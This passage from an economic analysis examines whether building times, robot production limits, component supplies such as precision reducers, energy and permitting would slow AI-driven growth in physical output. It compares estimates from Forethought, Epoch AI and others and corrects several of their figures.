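Some capital would catch up much sooner because its makers already replace a large part of it every year. The half-life in the Solow example would be under 5 years if all capital wore out at 20% a year, roughly the rate for computing hardware, and 21 years if it all wore out at 2% a year, like long-lasting buildings.

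Growth was already uneven across sectors before AI could do most office work. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) describes a US economy in which AI-intensive sectors grow fast while construction and manufacturing lag. US investment in information-processing equipment and software rose by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. High interest rates also held back construction, so the gap between sectors does not cleanly measure how much AI can raise output without new plant.

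The forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* questions how much heavy plant will be needed to make what richer people want. They may spend less of their extra income on additional houses and aircraft, and more on medical devices and other light, complex goods. Much of the cost of such goods is skilled design work, which AI could make cheaper. This is a good reason not to assume that tenfold output needs ten times as much concrete. But the post also gives semiconductors as an example of these goods, and chip factories are among the slowest plants to build.

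### Slow adoption has a different cause

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point to yearly growth, which he calls a guess. At that rate, the 1.46-fold gain in the example would take 76 years. His reasons mainly concern slow adoption and regulation rather than construction. Government and the sectors it subsidises make up much of the economy, and he expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. Their share of spending also tends to grow as efficient sectors get cheaper. And even if AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, patients still have to wait for the US drug regulator to approve them.

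Cowen also notes that electricity took up to forty years to spread, and that North American growth has rarely been far from 2% for long, despite enormous changes in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those technologies let people increase the labour supply by investing. Their reply is strong if AI can do almost any job, but weaker if it can do only office work, because the remaining human tasks would still limit output. Some of Cowen's slow sectors can also lose customers to competitors. A university that votes against using AI may lose students to one that uses it. Drug regulators don't face this competition, because a drug company cannot choose another regulator.

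The two kinds of delay need different remedies. If ten times the cognitive labour is available but organisations use only a third of it, output rises 1.5-fold instead of 2.2-fold at an elasticity of 1. Organisations would then need to change their rules and working methods, because new factories would not put the unused copies to work. The causes of delay can overlap, as they did when owners redesigned their factories for electric motors.

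Prices would help show whether scarce plant or slow adoption is limiting output. If plant is scarce, the return on existing factories should rise sharply, their owners should add shifts, and equipment makers should have long waiting lists. If adoption is slow, AI companies should have idle chips and cut their prices, and the return on other plant should rise much less.

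## Whether AI and robots can shorten building times

Every estimate so far takes the speed of building as given. But AI could plan construction better, and robots able to do manual work could ease the shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. If such robots and automated factories also built more robots, factories and power plants, physical production might grow faster with each round, a process called an industrial explosion.

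Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots and other machines take over all physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would do the copying by making the parts for the machines that make the parts. In the last stage, very small machines do the building. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones because they have more surface for their weight and so can take in material faster.

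Forethought expects this to start later than a software intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. Data on physical work costs more to collect than documents or screen recordings. And even with a perfect design, factories would need years to make millions of humanoid robots.

### People working under AI direction

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise them from moment to moment. It could also improve the layout of a factory or coordinate hundreds of people on a building site. This needs no new kind of robot, so it could begin early. Forethought estimates the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

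| Source of the gain | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into manual work |
| Total | about 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

The third factor is the weakest. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the number of manual workers would not double even if every office worker switched to manual work. The first two factors probably overlap, because some top firms lead by hiring the best workers. Other top firms have better machines, which advice cannot supply. Another commenter thought the estimate was too low, since a few workers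 may be many times better than the average, but someone replied that researchers find such extremes mainly in elite office jobs.

Forethought estimates a sixfold gain from better workers and better-run firms together, but it uses a factor of only 2 to 4 when it estimates how fast factories could multiply, because new factories are hard to build quickly. If every step of a two-year project went two to four times as fast, the project would take 6 to 12 months.

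### How soon robots could double

The number of robots in the world last doubled in about six years. To estimate how fast robots could double once they do all the work themselves, Forethought first asks how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment:

doubling time = value of the plant ÷ value added per year

Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. For US manufacturing in 2022, the note divides $5.4 billion of plant by $2.6 billion of value added to get a doubling time of 2.1 years. Both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) gives value added as $2,684.5 billion, and $5.4 trillion of plant is plausible because the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) gives $33.7 trillion for all private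 business plant and equipment. The doubling time is unchanged because the same error affects both figures. The note's summary table also inverts the division, which would give about half a year, but the calculation in the text is right.

Forethought then adjusts the figures. They leave out the cost of human labour, but robots could work day and night, which should more than make up for this. AI management could also make plants two to four times as productive. With these adjustments, Forethought estimates a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

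This calculation shows how fast factories could multiply if they made only more factories. At present they mostly make other things, and a dairy, for example, cannot switch to making machine tools. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026), US investment in factory buildings was $124 billion in 2022, less than 5% of manufacturing's value added. The calculation also leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to grow to supply the factories.

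The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so it earns $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar result in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They start from a $50,000 salary, multiply it by five for longer hours, subtract $25,000 for running costs, and find that the robot pays for itself in less than six months.

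Robots could take longer than five months to double in number even if each one pays for itself in that time. A robot's price includes only a small share of its factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for perhaps ten years. If robots are to double every year, new factories must pay for themselves within a year, which raises that part of the cost tenfold. Rushing construction also costs extra. Forethought thinks these extra costs become small at a doubling time of about two years, then shortens that time by up to half because AI would replace expensive human planning. This again gives a doubling time of about a year, but Forethought puts less weight on this method.

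The robots also need capital to work with. If each required $390,000 of it, the current average per employed American, a robot and its capital would together pay for themselves in two years, though the capital would earn something too.

The note is inconsistent about the final figure, which is about a year in its main text and summary table but "a few years" at the end of its appendix. One to three years seems a fair reading of its evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which automated factories can reproduce themselves every two years, but only three quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods. The stock of factories therefore grows 1.75-fold every two years, which means it doubles about every 2.5 years.

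### Why building time still matters

Forethought calls construction time a small factor, because builders have finished some very ambitious factories in under a year. A simple calculation shows when it stops being small. Let r be the value of new plant that existing plant can make each year, as a multiple of its own value, and let L be the years from starting a plant to using it. The plant that opens today is what builders could afford to start L years ago, when the stock was smaller. With steady growth at rate g,

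g = r × e^(−g × L), and doubling time = 0.69 ÷ g

US manufacturing has an r of about 0.5. The other columns show what happens if AI makes plants two or four times as productive. The calculations assume that all output goes into new plant and that nothing wears out.

| Building time | Doubling time at r = 0.5 | At r = 1 | At r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.35 years |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
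| 2 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 years | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

A four-year building time is tolerable at today's productivity, but it would cancel much of the speedup AI could bring. With no building time, plants that are four times as productive double four times as fast. With a building time of four years, about as long as a new fab takes, they double only about twice as fast. To go much faster, AI would also have to shorten the building time. Cutting it from four years to one would reduce the last doubling time in the table from 1.7 years to 0.8.

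### Why doublings might get faster

Forethought expects the doubling time to fall as production grows. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, a pattern called a learning or experience curve. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total installed. Forethought estimates from studies of many industries that robots would have to double one to five times before their cost halved. The same income would then pay for twice as many robots, so their growth rate would double.

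Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots grows 512-fold in about five years, compared with nine years without learning.

The note extrapolates the curve to the point where energy limits growth. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots that used 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so production could grow about a billionfold. By then the doubling time would be a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest case. The last result shows that the curve is unreliable when extrapolated that far. Forethought estimates the limit at days or weeks, by comparison with fruit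 flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations take about six weeks.

The weakest assumption is that halving a robot's cost also halves the time it takes to make. Lower costs let builders start more factories with the same money, but each factory may take as long as before. In the table above, halving the cost of plant has the same effect as doubling r. If building still takes a year, the doubling time falls from 2.0 years to 1.2, compared with 1.0 if building time also halved. Each further halving of cost helps less.

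The billionfold growth also applies only to humanoids, which started from almost nothing. People have been learning to build steelworks, machine tools and power stations for more than a century. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, humanity now produces energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth, so using 5% would be a 500-fold increase. If the rest of industry grew by the same factor, it would double about nine times. On the middle learning curve, its doubling time would fall from a year to about six weeks, not to a few hours.

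Some of the evidence for the curve is also questionable. Forethought takes its figure for the whole economy, three doublings, from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. But that figure seems to describe how productivity responds to research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a very similar estimate from Bloom and colleagues in that way. The figure applies to production only if research grows in step with output.

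The comparison with flies doesn't show how fast a whole robot industry can grow. Flies show that something with a brain and moving parts can reproduce within days, but they feed on sugars and proteins that other organisms have made. A robot industry would have to double its mines, refineries and power supply as well as its robots.

### What factories run by people could make by 2030

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from Epoch AI, look at the period before robots can do much to build other robots. They assume that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run the expansion. They start from estimated production in 2025:

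| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because production is still tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Robotic arms already do real work in car and electronics plants, and their production takes eight years to double. Factories could presumably make more arms if demand were higher, so this slow growth doesn't show how fast robot production could expand.

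If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand jumped, the first step would be to build new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider 6 to 9 months possible in China if cost is no constraint, although 10 to 12 is usual. Building a factory takes more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant is faster there. Ford's Louisville plant switched to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

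Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building these plants would take 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. To estimate the floor area, they took the production target that the robot maker Agility has set for its own factory and cut it by 40%. The reduced target is still 12 to 40 times the factory's current output.

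The tightest limit in the report is the supply of precision reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The humanoid in the report uses six planetary reducers, one of the main types. Suppliers make about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other customer gets any. Cameras, batteries and bearings are already made in enormous numbers for other industries, so their supply is not a limit.

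Reducers are easier to make than chips because they need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require a cleanroom. Denain and Rivière think production could rise 10- to 30-fold after a jump in demand. They conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. One reason for caution is that Tesla's latest design has about 50 motorised joints per hand. If most manufacturers copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

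Even at the lowest of these figures, production doubles about every nine months from 2025. But the robots would be a small share of the world's workforce. If each did the work of six people, as Forethought assumes, 3 million robots would do the work of 18 million people, while billions of people do physical work.

A small number of robots could have a larger effect if their owners used them all to build robot factories. By Denain and Rivière's count, building and running the 20 plants takes at most 160,000 people, and about 27,000 such robots could do that work. But a large country could also hire 160,000 people, so a shortage of workers is unlikely to delay these plants. Replacing the workers with robots would therefore shorten the schedule only if the robots worked faster or for more hours.

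### Wartime production

Denain and Rivière also looked at what happened when wars suddenly raised demand. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after the shock.

| Product | Growth factor before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
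| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

From the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude the extremes of rubber and drones, they conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Applied to humanoids from the end of 2027, this gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, well above the estimate based on factories and reducers. The lower estimate is more convincing, because a growth rate taken from tank production doesn't account for the supply of reducers that humanoids need.

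Synthetic rubber may be the closest parallel to a new robot industry, since the United States made almost none before the war. Output grew 4.65-fold a year, faster than anything else in the table, but the industry took four years to build even though the government paid whatever was necessary.

A wartime government can order car makers to build tanks, but there might be nobody with that power in a robot boom. However, a robot that could replace a manual worker would be worth far more to manufacturers than a tank contract. The wartime cases therefore don't set a firm upper limit on speed.

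### Converting the car industry

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gets a much larger number by assuming that car factories switch to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, that is 135 billion kg of machinery. A robot weighs about 80 kg, and Todd assumes that the converted plants would be half as efficient:

135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg = 844 million robots a year

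Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry might reach that number in under five years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a range of 100 million to a billion for the same idea.

Measuring by weight understates the difficulty of making 844 million robots. At six planetary reducers each, they would need about 5 billion reducers, some 1,700 times what suppliers make now. Five years is also very fast. Output would have to grow nearly tenfold every year to go from Todd's starting point of 10,000 robots a year to 844 million, which is twice the growth rate of wartime rubber production.

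One reader of Todd's post argued that factories rarely limit production, because car plants depend on several layers of suppliers and a single missing part can stop the line. Each robot would also need calibration and a trial run before delivery. The reader expected the whole process to take 20 years, which seems too pessimistic if reducer makers can expand as fast as Denain and Rivière think. But the reader was right to focus on suppliers. Ford's experience shows that a company can convert an assembly hall in less than a year, but its suppliers don't expand any faster as a result.

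Todd also considers the case without conversion, in which production would take 17 years to reach a billion if it doubled every year, as Tesla's car output did in many years. He guesses that very capable AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as anything in the past. That would cut the 17 years to between 20 months and eight and a half years. This range is too wide to show whether building would still be slow.

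### Steps that AI may not speed up

Another reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that it ignores Amdahl's law, a rule from computing much like the weak-link argument:

new time = time for the unchanged steps + time for the other steps ÷ speed-up

In a two-year project, design, management and manual work might take 16 months, and approvals, waiting for concrete to harden and final tests the other eight. If AI makes the design, management and manual work ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 1.6 = 9.6 months. However fast that work becomes, the project can't take less than eight months. In real projects, some of these steps happen at the same time, so speeding up a step that isn't delaying completion doesn't shorten the project.

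Some of the remaining steps are physical. Concrete usually needs about four weeks to reach its specified strength, and a new production line needs trial runs before it works reliably. AI could shorten these steps by choosing faster-setting materials or learning more from each trial run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the argument that extra thinking can replace some experiments and extends it to research in general. The argument is less convincing for final tests, which are meant to find faults that the designers missed.

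Permitting is in principle the easiest of these steps to shorten, because governments can change their own rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if even one country waived permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and that this prospect would put pressure on the others. If that country started with a tenth of the world's industry and doubled it every two years, while industry elsewhere grew by 3% a year, it would have more than half after about seven years. The argument holds if the country can get the machines and materials it needs, but some of the most important machines come from a single foreign supplier, such as ASML.

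The difference between six to nine months in China and more than two years in the West also shows that much of the Western building time is not physically necessary. Western builders could shorten it considerably without AI, but so far they have not, and better AI planning would not by itself remove whatever has stopped them.

Energy also limits how fast factories can multiply. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar-powered factory cannot double faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make more panels. Another reader, who put this at about a year for present panels, answered that better technology could shorten it a great deal, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles in days. Both are right, but better technology would help only later, because the first few doublings would have to use something close to today's panels. If panels took a year to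 collect the energy needed to replace themselves, and half of their energy ran the factories, doubling would take two years. Early growth could be faster only if the factories used other energy sources or took electricity from existing customers.

Raw materials are unlikely to run out early. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that raising world energy use a hundredfold with solar power would take 20 billion tons of copper. Known and suspected deposits hold about 6.6 billion. They add that the Earth's crust contains 132 trillion tons and that 15% of it would be enough, but the correct figure is 0.015%. Extracting each ton from ordinary rock would, however, mean processing about 17,000 tons of rock. A tenfold increase in energy use would need only about 2 billion tons of copper, less than geologists have already found. In the first decade, the limit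 would therefore be how fast companies can build mines, which are also physical capital.

Forethought expects industry to get around shortages as it has in the past, by using less of the scarce material, switching to other materials or improving mining. These responses also take time, and the faster production grows, the less time there is for them. Forethought also acknowledges that one kind of equipment with a slow learning curve could hold back all the others if nothing can replace it. Reducers could hold back humanoids in this way, and memory chips already hold back AI hardware. If robot production doubled every year but the supply of an essential part doubled only every four years, robot production would soon slow to the part's rate.

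### Evidence from real projects

It is hard to tell from a project's speed whether AI contributed. Colossus opened quickly largely because xAI started with an existing building, and Tesla's eight-month construction of its Shanghai factory required no advanced AI. US investment in factory buildings nearly tripled from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then fell to $219 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Some of the rise reflects higher prices, but it shows how much a country can increase building just by spending more.

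A fair test would compare how long one company took to build similar plants in the same region before and after it started using AI, measured from the decision to build. Data centers suit this test because developers build many nearly identical halls. For fabs, the time from installing the machines to reaching a normal yield is also worth measuring, because engineers spend that period searching large amounts of data for faults, and AI might be good at this. A shorter construction phase would not bring a plant into use sooner if the site still had to wait for grid power.
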